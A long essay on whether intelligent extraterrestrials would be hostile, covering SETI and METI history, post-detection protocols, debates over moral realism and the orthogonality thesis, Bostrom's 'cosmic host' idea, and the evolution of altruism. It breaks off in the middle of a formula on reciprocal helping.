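# Would Intelligent Aliens Be Hostile? Intelligence, Altruism and the Risk of Conflict

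## The question, the terms and the main positions

Extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) means a being or civilisation from beyond Earth, biological or artificial, that can build technology. Astronomers have searched for it with radio telescopes since 1960, and for most of that time people have disagreed over how it would treat us. Some scientists in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) assumed that a civilisation much older than ours would be benevolent. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin warned that it might not be.

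The hopeful case is an argument about survival. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster, reasoned that a species able to destroy itself lasts only if it learns to restrain its aggression, so any civilisation old enough for us to hear from would be peaceful. Bill Diamond, president of the SETI Institute in California, still makes a similar argument. In Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), he says that any civilisation at our stage must face the consequences of its own technology, such as climate change, and that a society that survives them has probably become "fairly benevolent", with no motive for killing others. In 1974 Frank Drake, who ran the first modern search, was confident enough to announce humanity to a distant star cluster using the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico.

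Hawking told the newspaper El País that advanced aliens would "perhaps become nomads" who set out to conquer and settle any planet they could reach, and he compared their arrival to that of Columbus, as Live Science reported in *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?* Brin mainly objects to the assumption that aliens would be altruistic. He thinks SETI's supporters have projected the ideals of modern Western liberals onto the cosmos, even though biologists rarely find selfless generosity on Earth. He considers outright conquest unlikely and favours listening, but wants humanity to hold off transmitting until it knows much more. Hawking also supported listening, so "pessimist" is a loose label for both men. In July 2015 he joined Drake at the Royal Society in London to announce Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year, $100 million search, as MacMahon and Czech recount in *The First Decade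 of Breakthrough Listen* (2026).

Others decline to predict. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain that most writers on contact pick one scenario based on their own hopes or fears. They instead collected many scenarios and sorted them by whether humanity would gain, lose or hardly notice. A relatively large number were harmful, but they are right to warn against reading that as a forecast, because a writer can divide one kind of disaster into ten scenarios without making disaster any likelier.

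None of these people could point to an actual case, because no one had confirmed a detection of ETI by early December 2026. At that time, Último Segundo's *Cientistas procuram alienígenas em quase 2 trilhões de estrelas* (2026) reported the results of a search with South Africa's MeerKAT telescope. Astronomers had examined 18 galaxy clusters, which contain nearly two trillion stars, and detected 6.3 million radio signals. No credible candidate remained after they filtered out interference from human technology. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026), another team looked for unexplained radio emission from stars within about 326 light years and found nothing that merited priority follow-up.

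Astronomers using the Allen Telescope Array in California have picked out 25 "signals of interest" and scheduled further observations. Adevărul's *Oamenii de știință care caută forme de viață extraterestre* notes that 14 of them came from one patch of sky in a single session, at closely spaced frequencies, and that no evidence so far points to an alien source. Breakthrough Listen's experience is a reason for caution. Its best-known candidate, a signal that seemed to come from the direction of Proxima Centauri, passed every filter the team then had. MacMahon and Czech explain that the team eventually found similar signals while the telescope was pointing elsewhere and concluded that the source was human.

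### Must, tend to, could

People on both sides of the dispute often confuse three claims. The first is that an intelligent species must be prosocial, meaning disposed to benefit others. The second is that more intelligent species are more likely to be prosocial. The third is that an intelligent species could be hostile.

The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because a single counterexample is enough. If a highly intelligent species that is indifferent to everyone else exists, or even could exist, intelligence does not guarantee kindness. The correlation claim could still be true, just as height helps in basketball even though some very tall people play badly. Testing it requires a sample of species, or a mechanism that would produce the link, and the only sample available comes from one planet.

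A true correlation might also comfort us less than it seems to. It requires only that

P(prosocial | high intelligence) > P(prosocial | low intelligence),

and this holds if the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5, but equally if they are 0.2 and 0.1. In the second case intelligence doubles the chance of a friendly neighbour and most neighbours are still unfriendly.

The possibility claim is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because it doesn't indicate how worried to be. Refuting the necessity claim nearly establishes the possibility claim, but it must still be shown that a species that is not prosocial could be hostile rather than merely indifferent.

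Diamond claims a correlation ("probably") and Hawking a possibility ("perhaps"), so both could be right. In practice, they differ over how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe. Diamond infers benevolence from survival, and intelligence hardly enters into his argument. A civilisation could last because it is cautious, well policed or lucky. Evidence that intelligence makes creatures kinder would not show that old civilisations are kind, or vice versa. And the restraint that stops a species from destroying itself applies among its own members and need not extend to anyone else.

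### What the words mean

Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals across many kinds of situation. A person who can farm, bargain and mend an engine has more of it than a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Which goals the person pursues is a separate matter, so a doctor and a poisoner may be equally intelligent. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Someone who rejects the thesis can accept this definition and still maintain that intelligence leads to good goals, but they would have to show that it does.

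Prosocial behaviour benefits others, whatever the motive. A merchant who ships grain to a hungry city for profit behaves prosocially. Altruism is narrower, because the helper must also lose something by helping. Biologists and psychologists use the word differently. For biologists, the loss is in reproduction. A bird whose alarm call draws a hawk towards it is an altruist if the call lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of its neighbours, whatever the bird feels. For psychologists, the motive matters. A father who sits up all night with a sick child purely for the child's sake is an altruist in their sense, though a biologist would say his care furthers his own reproduction.

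Hostility means acting with the intention of harming another, as an end or as a means. Raiders who kill farmers out of hatred are hostile, and so are raiders who kill them only to take their land. Indifference means giving no weight to another's interests. A road crew that paves over an ants' nest kills the ants without intending to harm them. A species could likewise be neither prosocial nor hostile and still be lethal. Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction, dividing their harmful scenarios into intentional and unintentional harm.

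Their second distinction is between civilisations with selfish ethics and those with universalist ethics. A selfish civilisation places intrinsic value only on what happens to its own members. A universalist one gives equal weight to the same good wherever it occurs, so if it values life, it values ours as much as its own. They point out that much human ethics is selfish by this standard, because it places intrinsic value only on human life and happiness. An alien civilisation could treat its own members as well as we treat ours at our best and still place no intrinsic value on us.

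### Why the other side would probably be ahead

The values of an ETI matter so much because its abilities would probably far exceed ours. Baum and colleagues give two reasons to expect this, the first of which is timing. Humans have had radio for about a century, on a planet 4.5 billion years old. Another civilisation is very unlikely to have developed radio in the same century, and one that has not developed it yet cannot contact us. Any civilisation that does contact us has probably had radio for much longer than we have.

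A simplified model makes the size of the effect plain. Suppose that civilisations arise at a steady rate and that each lasts L years after it invents radio, where L is at least a century. One picked at random from those alive today is equally likely to be at any point in its span, so the chance that it has had radio for longer than we have is

1 − 100/L.

If civilisations last 200 years, the chance is one in two. At 1,000 years it is nine in ten, and at a million years 9,999 in 10,000. The argument depends on at least some civilisations surviving for a long time. If lifetimes vary, the long-lived ones make up a disproportionate share of those that exist at any moment, which strengthens the argument.

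The ages of stars also suggest that alien civilisations would be older than ours, though less strongly than some accounts imply. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that 75 per cent of the stars in the galactic habitable zone, the part of the galaxy best suited to complex life, are older than the Sun. They also cite a count of nearby, roughly Sun-like stars that found only about 53 per cent to be older. Even the lower figure leaves plenty of room for civilisations much older than ours, since a head start of one per cent of the Earth's age is 45 million years. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, work on the assumption that anyone transmitting to us probably arose much earlier than humans did.

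The second reason is that we would only encounter civilisations able to contact us. Even a civilisation younger than ours would have to be more advanced to reach us, because we cannot cross interstellar space. This argument is convincing for visitors but weaker for senders of radio messages, because humans already transmit to other stars and a civilisation at our level could do the same.

If the technological gap between humanity and ETI is as large as it looks, the ETI would largely decide how contact went. Baum and colleagues think humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, perhaps so badly that our civilisation ended, while a civilisation that chose to help might solve many of our problems. They also suggest that distance might make interstellar war too hard to coordinate, since a message to a planet 50 light years away and its reply would take a century.

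An alien population could also be as divided as ours, with factions that want different things. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who worked on the first rules for handling a detection, says in Central Florida Public Media's programme that a friendly civilisation might not stay friendly over the thousands of years a conversation could take.

### Sending messages, and who decides

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), or active SETI, means deliberately transmitting to possible aliens, whereas SETI only searches for their signals. The best-known case is Drake's Arecibo message of 16 November 1974. Its 1,679 bits could be arranged as 73 lines of 23 to form a crude picture of a human figure, DNA, the solar system and the telescope. Its target was about 21,000 light years away, so no reply could arrive for about 42,000 years. Later senders have chosen closer targets. Digital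 Trends reported in *Scientists hope their latest alien invitation won't trigger an invasion of Earth* that one METI group transmitted to a star system 70 trillion miles (about 12 light years) away, near enough for a reply within a human lifetime.

Whether such messages add to the danger depends partly on how easily aliens can already detect Earth. Baum and colleagues supposed that an advanced civilisation within 100 light years could pick up our earliest radio broadcasts. Other sources suggest that our leaked signals are harder to detect. According to The Planetary Society's *How do humans try to communicate with aliens?*, aliens could recognise the radar signals that escape from Earth only if they lived not much farther away than the nearest star system. Sheikh and colleagues cite calculations that the strongest radiation leaking from Earth in all directions is thousands of times weaker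 than our strongest directed beams. A receiver far more sensitive than ours might make up for that difference, but a deliberate message still makes Earth easier to find. The dark forest hypothesis holds that civilisations keep silent because others may destroy any that reveals itself, and for anyone who takes it seriously, being easier to find is reason enough to stop sending messages.

Objections to transmitting need not assume that aliens are hostile. An October 2006 editorial in *Nature* granted that the risks might be slim but still called for wide consultation before anyone transmits. *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (Centauri Dreams, 2016) describes a privately funded transmission that cost about $100,000 and carried a message composed by two people. It objects that individuals are making significant decisions without consensus or serious public reflection. Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher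 at Bonn University, argues that a sender speaks for all of humanity, and for future generations, without their consent, which would be a problem even if every alien were kind. Diamond, though optimistic about aliens, says that METI is not happening at present because it is so controversial.

Existing rules deal with replies. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body with a standing SETI committee, adopted its first declaration on what to do after a detection in 1989. According to Centauri Dreams, people disagreed over whether a second document, on transmissions from Earth, should apply only to replies or also to messages sent before any detection, and the dispute complicated the work. The committee's 1995 draft dealt with replies.

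The declaration was revised in 2010 and again from 2022 to 2026. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), Garrett, Denning and colleagues describe how the clause on replies changed during the last revision. The October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, the August 2025 draft offered milder wording for discussion, and the September 2025 draft opposed any reply before international consultation. Garrett and colleagues had invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, and 30 answered the questions about its content. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the update, which overstates participation if it refers to the same consultation.

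The International Academy of Astronautics' current *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* is dated 1 June 2026. Under its seventh principle, researchers who have confirmed a detection should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies on whether and how to answer, and "no reply should be sent" in the meantime. The procedure for those consultations is left to a separate agreement. The Declaration is a statement of good practice for the SETI community, with no signatories or penalties. A footnote excludes METI before a confirmed detection, so a group that has detected nothing can transmit to any star without breaching the Declaration.

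## Does greater intelligence bring better values? The philosophical arguments

Some philosophers think that a clever enough species would discover ethics much as it would discover that there is no largest prime number. If they are right, a civilisation a million years ahead of us in physics is probably ahead of us in ethics as well, and we could expect it to treat us decently. The parts of this argument come from different people, few of whom were thinking about aliens. It has four premises:

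1. There are moral truths that hold for every rational being.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would find them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. They require it to treat humans well.

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant defended the first and third claims. The moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer offer reasons to believe the second. Kant supports the fourth because humans can reason, and Singer supports it because they can suffer.

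The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If the argument fails, aliens could still be kind for another reason, such as an evolved tendency to help.

### Moral truths for every rational being

Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, whatever its species. He took the possibility of non-human rational beings seriously, and in 1755 he published speculations about the inhabitants of other planets. His basic test, the categorical imperative, is to act only on a rule that you could also will everyone to follow. For example, a man might borrow money on a promise he intends to break. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. This reasoning makes no reference to human biology, so a rational alien should reach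 the same verdict.

Starting in the late 1950s, a few lawyers tried to use Kant's categorical imperative to derive rules for dealing with aliens, a project they called metalaw. As Bohlander explains in *Metalaw*, they changed the Golden Rule to "Do unto others as they would be done by". The change is sensible, since what pleases a human might poison an alien. But Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, thought the categorical imperative itself was the flaw, because Kant had not considered minds very different from ours. That is a little unfair to Kant's intentions, but the difficulty is real. *Xenology* describes a possible species that needs cannibalism to survive. Its members might gladly will that everyone, themselves included, be eaten in old age. Their rule would pass Kant's test but horrify us, so two species could share the form of the moral law and disagree about much of its content.

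The philosopher Holmes Rolston has suggested that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. He thinks we would learn more about what we share with aliens by asking them whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just than by asking them the value of π. In *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, the theologian Ted Peters finds versions of the rule in Confucius, the Mahabharata and the Gospel of Matthew. This gives Rolston some support, but all of those texts come from one species, whose members have to live together. Physicists can also check relativity against clocks and the orbit of Mercury, so a human and an alien who disagreed about it would know how to settle it. Nobody has proposed a comparable measurement for the Golden Rule. Mathematicians have no such measurements either, but when they disagree they can usually find the faulty step in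 a proof, which moral philosophers can rarely do with an argument.

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove that any agent with goals must grant other agents the rights it claims for itself. An agent needs freedom and some degree of well-being to pursue its goals, so it must regard both as necessary goods and therefore, Gewirth argued, claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Everyone else with purposes has the same ground, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself. If the argument worked, it would apply to any alien capable of building a radio telescope. The weak step is from needing something to having a right to it. Without contradicting itself, an alien could admit that it needs freedom and that we need ours, and conclude only that we are rivals.

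The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse took up the question in his 1985 essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* In his general view of ethics, there is no independent moral truth for humans and Andromedans to share. He calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans" in Sommers' *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, and concludes in *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* that Darwinism leads to a kind of relativism. The best-known illustration comes from Charles Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if humans lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

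Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, accepts that our morality comes from an evolved capacity but argues, against Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson, that a radically different moral system is impossible. One could defend such a position by saying that Darwin's bees, which kill for the good of the hive, share our concern for the common good and differ only in how they serve it. That would make Richards's disagreement with Ruse and Wilson smaller than it looks. But the bees would still kill their brothers, and aliens who cared only about their own common good could still harm us.

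Ruse's argument has a gap too. Evolution also produced our eyes, and most of what we see is really there. To show that moral beliefs are different, he needs to show that evolution would have given us these beliefs whether or not they were true.

### Whether an intelligent species would find them

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. She asks realists how those truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values. If there is no relation, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values matched the moral truths, as if sailors bound for Bermuda had let the wind and tides steer and still arrived. Realists could reply that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better. Street thinks there is a simpler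 explanation, which is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children is truly good.

If Street is right, a species with a different evolutionary history would have developed different values and be just as sure that they were correct. She thinks anti-realists escape her dilemma because they hold that moral truth depends on the attitudes of those who judge, so there is no independent truth for evolution to have led us away from. But on that view there is also no reason to expect aliens to share our values.

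Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies to Street by considering two cases. If a normative claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true, then evolution has led us to a true belief by making us think pain is bad, and the realist can explain this without any miracle. If the claim is false, we are badly wrong about value, and realists should accept the sceptical conclusion. He argues that Street has given realists no new reason to worry in either case. This seems a fair defence of the consistency of realism, but it helps less with aliens, because it gives no reason to think that a species which evolved to value something else would be equally lucky.

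A more natural reply to Street is that intelligence can correct for evolution's influence on our moral beliefs, just as it let us discover quantum mechanics, which natural selection did not prepare us for. Street answers that when we examine one moral belief we have to rely on others, which evolution has also shaped. Physicists can run experiments that contradict what they want to believe, but it is hard to say what would play that role in ethics. Pain is perhaps the best candidate, since a creature in agony hardly needs a theory to know that something is bad. This gives the creature a reason to relieve its own pain, but it still needs a reason to care about the pain of others.

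In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that creatures that live in groups and can speak will sometimes have to justify their conduct to one another. Saying "because it suits me" persuades nobody, so they look for reasons that others can accept, and such reasons give the speaker's interests no special weight. Once they reason this way, they have trouble explaining why they should consider only the interests of their own tribe, nation or species. Singer compares reason to an escalator because those who begin reasoning may end up going further than they intended.

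Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights* gives an example of concern for another species. Its author asks students whether scientists could rightly have killed and dissected E.T., the stranded alien of Steven Spielberg's film, for the sake of very interesting research. They unanimously say no. As the essay points out, they recognise feelings very like their own in E.T., and humans have no history of eating his kind. Both of these reasons for concern might be missing when an alien species decided how to treat us.

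Singer's mechanism also depends on having to justify one's conduct to others. An alien society has to justify itself to members who can object or rebel, but it may never have to justify anything to us. A single artificial mind that ran a whole civilisation might have nobody to persuade. It could follow Singer's reasoning as an intellectual exercise, but it would lack the social pressure that, on his account, got humans onto the "escalator of reason".

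In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories largely agree about which acts are wrong. One comes from Kant, one bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and one bases it on the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. He also hoped that people who knew all the relevant facts, shared the same concepts, thought carefully and were free of distorting influences would reach similar beliefs about what matters.

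Under the last condition, if a brilliant alien species disagreed with us after long reflection, Parfit could say that something had distorted its judgement, and the aliens could say the same about ours. Humans also developed all three theories. Their agreement would be much more convincing if aliens had developed one of them.

The second premise is fairly plausible if the first is true. It would be odd if a species could master every branch of mathematics but couldn't follow an argument about fairness. The doubt is mostly about whether there are any moral truths for it to discover.

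### Whether knowledge would move it to act

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot move anyone by itself. You can work out that the bridge ahead is out, but you have no motive to brake unless you want to stay alive. Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. But he thought most people have some natural sympathy for others, and an alien could have it too. That sympathy would come from the alien's desires, and better reasoning would not create it.

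The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar idea into the orthogonality thesis, which he stated with artificial minds in view. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this view, with a few exceptions, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

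The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Bostrom gives three ways in which it could survive even if some beliefs can motivate on their own:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs urged.
- It might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- It might be so strange that it had nothing corresponding to our beliefs and desires, and still be very good at steering the world towards some outcome.

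Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers prefer. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom is willing to grant Parfit's view that this preference is irrational, but points out that the man could still be very skilled at planning. A being could therefore build starships without being fully rational, if full rationality requires more than that skill.

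### What Armstrong adds, and what nobody has shown

The longest defence of the thesis here is *General Purpose Intelligence* by Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford and counted Gewirth's proof among the views he opposed. Armstrong first concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

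His argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward it receives. The same model works for any measurable goal. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires computations that no computer can perform. But suppose an agent with such powers tried to design a mind that could exist in our universe and would serve its goal. If it could succeed, such a mind is physically possible, even though its designer is not.

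Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world agent could have. It follows that no human society could pursue G effectively, even if it badly wanted to and had vast resources, that no alien society could do so, and that no evolutionary pressures could produce an intelligent creature that pursued G. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong, particularly the one about human societies. They all follow from the first claim, so they are not independent arguments against it. Still, one convincing example of a clever society devoted to a terrible end would refute the first claim for that end, and human history has some candidates. A critic could object that the members of such a society served the end out of fear or for pay and never wanted it for its own sake, though the victims would suffer much the same either way.

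Armstrong also argues against the view that minds converge as they improve. A designer with a selfish goal would do everything it could to make its successor keep that goal, and convergence would have to defeat every such attempt. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The example is not quite fair, because a chess program has no general understanding of the world, whereas the convergence argument concerns beings that understand a great deal.

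These arguments concern which minds are possible, so we can infer very little from them about how common hostile civilisations are. Suppose a galaxy has 1,000 highly intelligent civilisations. The orthogonality thesis is consistent with 999 of them being kind and one murderous, or the reverse. It is even consistent with all 1,000 being kind, as long as a murderous one could have existed. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that any combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to produce. Armstrong likewise says that he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in practice.

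So if the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but the two may still tend to go together. Nor does the thesis show that nearly all minds must lack concern for humans. Some people argue that they must because such concern is only one of countless possible goals, but evolution doesn't pick goals at random from the whole range. Bostrom himself expects evolved aliens to be much more like us than an artificial mind would have to be. They would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and members of a social species might resent free-riders or worry about their reputations. How selection would shape their treatment of outsiders is a question for biology.

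### Objections to the orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it relies on too narrow a notion of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that a superintelligent AI might destroy us. They say the claim that AI could outgrow our control requires general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. An argument that switches between these two meanings is invalid.

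One can raise the same objection about aliens. A species that crosses interstellar space surely has general intelligence, and creatures with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are worth having. But they need some standard by which to judge the answer, and if they use the values they already have, they may conclude that their goals are worth keeping. A person who loves her children can reflect on whether to go on loving them, and will generally find that she should. Müller and Cannon's objection would succeed if general intelligence supplied a standard independent of a creature's existing values. But that is what the first two premises of the convergence argument claim, so the objection cannot be used to prove them.

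*The Domain of Orthogonality*, an online essay, argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, so that nobody can grasp them and remain unmoved, then a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Bostrom answers that an agent might have perfect instrumental skill but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such truths fully. That answer protects the thesis but gives less support for using it to predict behaviour. If we grasp moral truths with the same general abilities we use in mathematics and science, a species that was brilliant at science but could not fully grasp moral truths would be rare, though perhaps possible.

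Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to critics depend on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. An engineer might be able to build a machine with such a goal, but evolved creatures don't seem to work that way. Humans want many things at once, and their priorities shift with age, company and argument. Bostrom accepts that our values drift, and he lists cases in which even a calculating agent would have reason to alter its own goals. For example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it. The thesis therefore allows that the values of the aliens we are most likely to worry about could change a good deal, though not necessarily for the better.

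### A species that understands ethics and is not moved

A hypothetical case makes the dispute over the third premise easier to judge. Suppose that a species has studied human ethics from all our books for a thousand years. Its scholars can predict how any conscientious person will judge any dilemma, find mistakes in arguments that human philosophers have missed, and write a sermon that makes a human congregation weep. The species also wants the metals in the Earth's crust, and it starts mining them even though it knows that this will kill everyone here and that we would call it murder.

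A moral internalist holds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Since the species has no such motive, the internalist concludes that it does not judge the mining to be wrong. It only knows what *humans* call wrong, as an atheist may know what canon law forbids. Some internalists make an exception for irrational agents, so they can say that the scholars do judge the mining to be wrong and that their failure to care is a failure of practical reason.

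Moral externalists think that someone can judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. On this view, the scholars may know that the mining is wrong, in the full sense of the word, and still be unmoved. Humans are moved by such knowledge because they also want to do what is right. The species lacks that desire but has made no mistake in its reasoning. Although Parfit hoped for moral agreement, he also insisted that having a reason to do something is different from being motivated to do it.

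An anti-realist denies that there is a moral truth independent of everyone's attitudes, so she doesn't think the scholars have missed one. Ruse would say that their genes and ours have produced different moralities. Street would say that what the species has reason to do depends on its own values, so the mining may not be a mistake by those values. An anti-realist can still condemn the miners, or use force against them, but she condemns them by standards they don't share.

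All three can accept everything the species does and disagree only about how to describe it. The exception is a strict internalist who also believes that anyone who understands ethics as well as these scholars do must make sincere moral judgements. She has to call the case impossible and say what the scholars, who can out-argue any human ethicist, have failed to grasp. She could answer that it is the wrongness itself. That may be true, but then we could tell whether they had grasped it only by seeing whether they started digging, not from their learning, conversation or technology. This makes the third premise the weakest of the four for anyone trying to infer an alien civilisation's conduct from its intelligence.

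### Whether the moral truths would protect humans

Even if the first three premises are true and aliens act on the correct ethics, we can't assume that we would be safe. The ethics most of us know forbids killing people, but we don't know what the correct ethics implies for creatures in our position.

Kant's ethics offers humans the firmest protection, because it forbids treating any rational being, humans included, merely as a means. Peters applies this principle to aliens roughly as intelligent as we are, and thinks we should accord them dignity and give up any right to exploit them. Taking our treatment of animals as his model, he says we should protect much less intelligent aliens from suffering, but he would not accord them the same dignity or entirely rule out exploiting them. A civilisation millions of years older than ours might well find us that far below it. If it adopted Peters'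 principles, it would try to protect us from suffering but might still exploit us.

Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we should treat them gently, but strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property against us. For Hume, justice is an arrangement among those who can benefit or hurt each other. If he was right, a species far stronger and more intelligent than us could understand justice completely and correctly conclude that it did not cover us. A Kantian would reply that any creature above a certain threshold of rationality is owed respect, however weak it is. But the aliens may set that threshold higher than we would.

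Singer's ethics has no such threshold, since every creature that can suffer counts. It could still endanger us, because giving everyone's interests equal weight means that ours can be outweighed. If destroying the Earth, with its eight billion people, were the only way to save 20 billion equally happy aliens, a simple utilitarian would have to approve.

*Alien Axiology*, an online essay arguing that intelligent species tend towards cooperation, describes aliens who share our values, sign a treaty promising not to harm us, and then kill billions. They reason that humans have a history of opportunistic violence and would one day destroy them, which would prevent them from keeping thousands of future agreements with other species. By breaking one promise, they can keep many more. The human survivors object that this is not what keeping a promise means. The essay argues that the aliens reason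 badly, and that a wiser species would hold back for fear of meeting someone stronger than itself. That may be true, but a species with moral concern and no malice could still commit such a massacre if it held the wrong moral theory or misjudged how dangerous we are.

Peters dismisses the hope that superior aliens will save us from our own habits as myth rather than science. He says that anyone who assumes evolution works elsewhere as it does here should expect hostility. That goes too far, since evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation. But he is right that nobody has evidence that such benevolent aliens exist.

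### Norms that advanced civilisations might share

Civilisations might come to behave alike without discovering any moral truth, just as drivers in one country all keep to the same side of the road. Bostrom (2024) develops this idea in a draft manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. By the cosmic host he means the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which could be civilisations spanning galaxies, superintelligent machines, whoever runs our world if it is a simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could. We may be living in a simulation, which somebody must be running. Or the universe may be infinite or one of many, in which case very advanced civilisations probably exist somewhere. He considers it far from certain that any exist in the part of the universe we can observe.

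He suggests several ways the members of a host might come to share norms. Enlightened minds might converge on the same preferences, as in the first two premises. Societies with advanced technology might drift towards the same values because they face similar conditions, whether or not those values are true. Or they might keep their different values and strike bargains. Civilisations in contact could develop norms through their dealings, as human societies have. Civilisations too far apart to communicate might still cooperate by predicting one another. If each can work out how the other would behave, and each is willing to help only those who would help in return, both have a reason to help.

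A newcomer would then have prudential reasons to respect the norms, since others might reward or punish it, and it might have moral reasons as well. Bostrom compares it to a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. Even if the passenger is strong enough to shut it, he may have reason to respect their wishes. Bostrom also asks why, if there are objective moral truths, our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding them than the average member of the host.

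This is a more promising route from intelligence to decent behaviour than the convergence argument, because even a creature with no interest in ethics can act out of prudence. Bostrom thinks superintelligences would presumably recognise the reasons for complying with cosmic norms, and he expects them to comply where those reasons are prudential. Where the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on their already having moral motives, since they could, like the miners, recognise the reasons without acting on them.

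The prudential argument also has weaknesses. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum essay on the manuscript, objects that the idea rests on ungrounded assumptions about what superintelligences would want, how rational and expansionist aliens are, and whether different minds would come to think alike, and that it may not be testable. Bostrom allows that the members of a host might be in conflict. A civilisation also has little to fear from the others if it expects no one to find out what it does on a remote planet.

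The norms also might not favour the weak. Bostrom considers ways a host might weigh each civilisation's wishes, from one vote per person to a system in which "more powerful civilizations have more votes". Under the second system, a civilisation confined to one planet would have almost no say and would depend on a stronger member caring what happened to it.

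## What evolutionary theory predicts about alien altruism

Natural selection should work against altruism, because a creature that reduces its own reproduction to help another reproduce leaves fewer descendants to inherit its tendency to help. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes helping as an act that lowers the helper's reproductive success by c and raises the recipient's by b. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3. If everyone helps, each individual gains 2 on average, compared with 0 if nobody helps. But a lone cheat among helpers gains 3 and loses nothing, so cheats multiply until no helpers remain.

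Helping can evolve only if the benefits tend to return to the helpers or their genes. This should hold on other planets too, since it depends only on creatures inheriting traits and competing. Biologists have found several ways for the benefits to return.

### Helping relatives and helping those who help back

The first way is to help relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if

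rb > c,

where r is relatedness, the probability that helper and recipient share a gene by descent. It is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its brother can raise three more, then rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the gene spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, rb is only 0.375 and the gene dies out. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which never breed but help the queen, their relative, to pass on the genes they share.

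Unrelated animals can also gain by taking turns to help, as the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out. Let w be the chance, after each exchange, that the same two individuals will meet again. They can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all, so if they always help each other, each gains

(b − c)/(1 − w).

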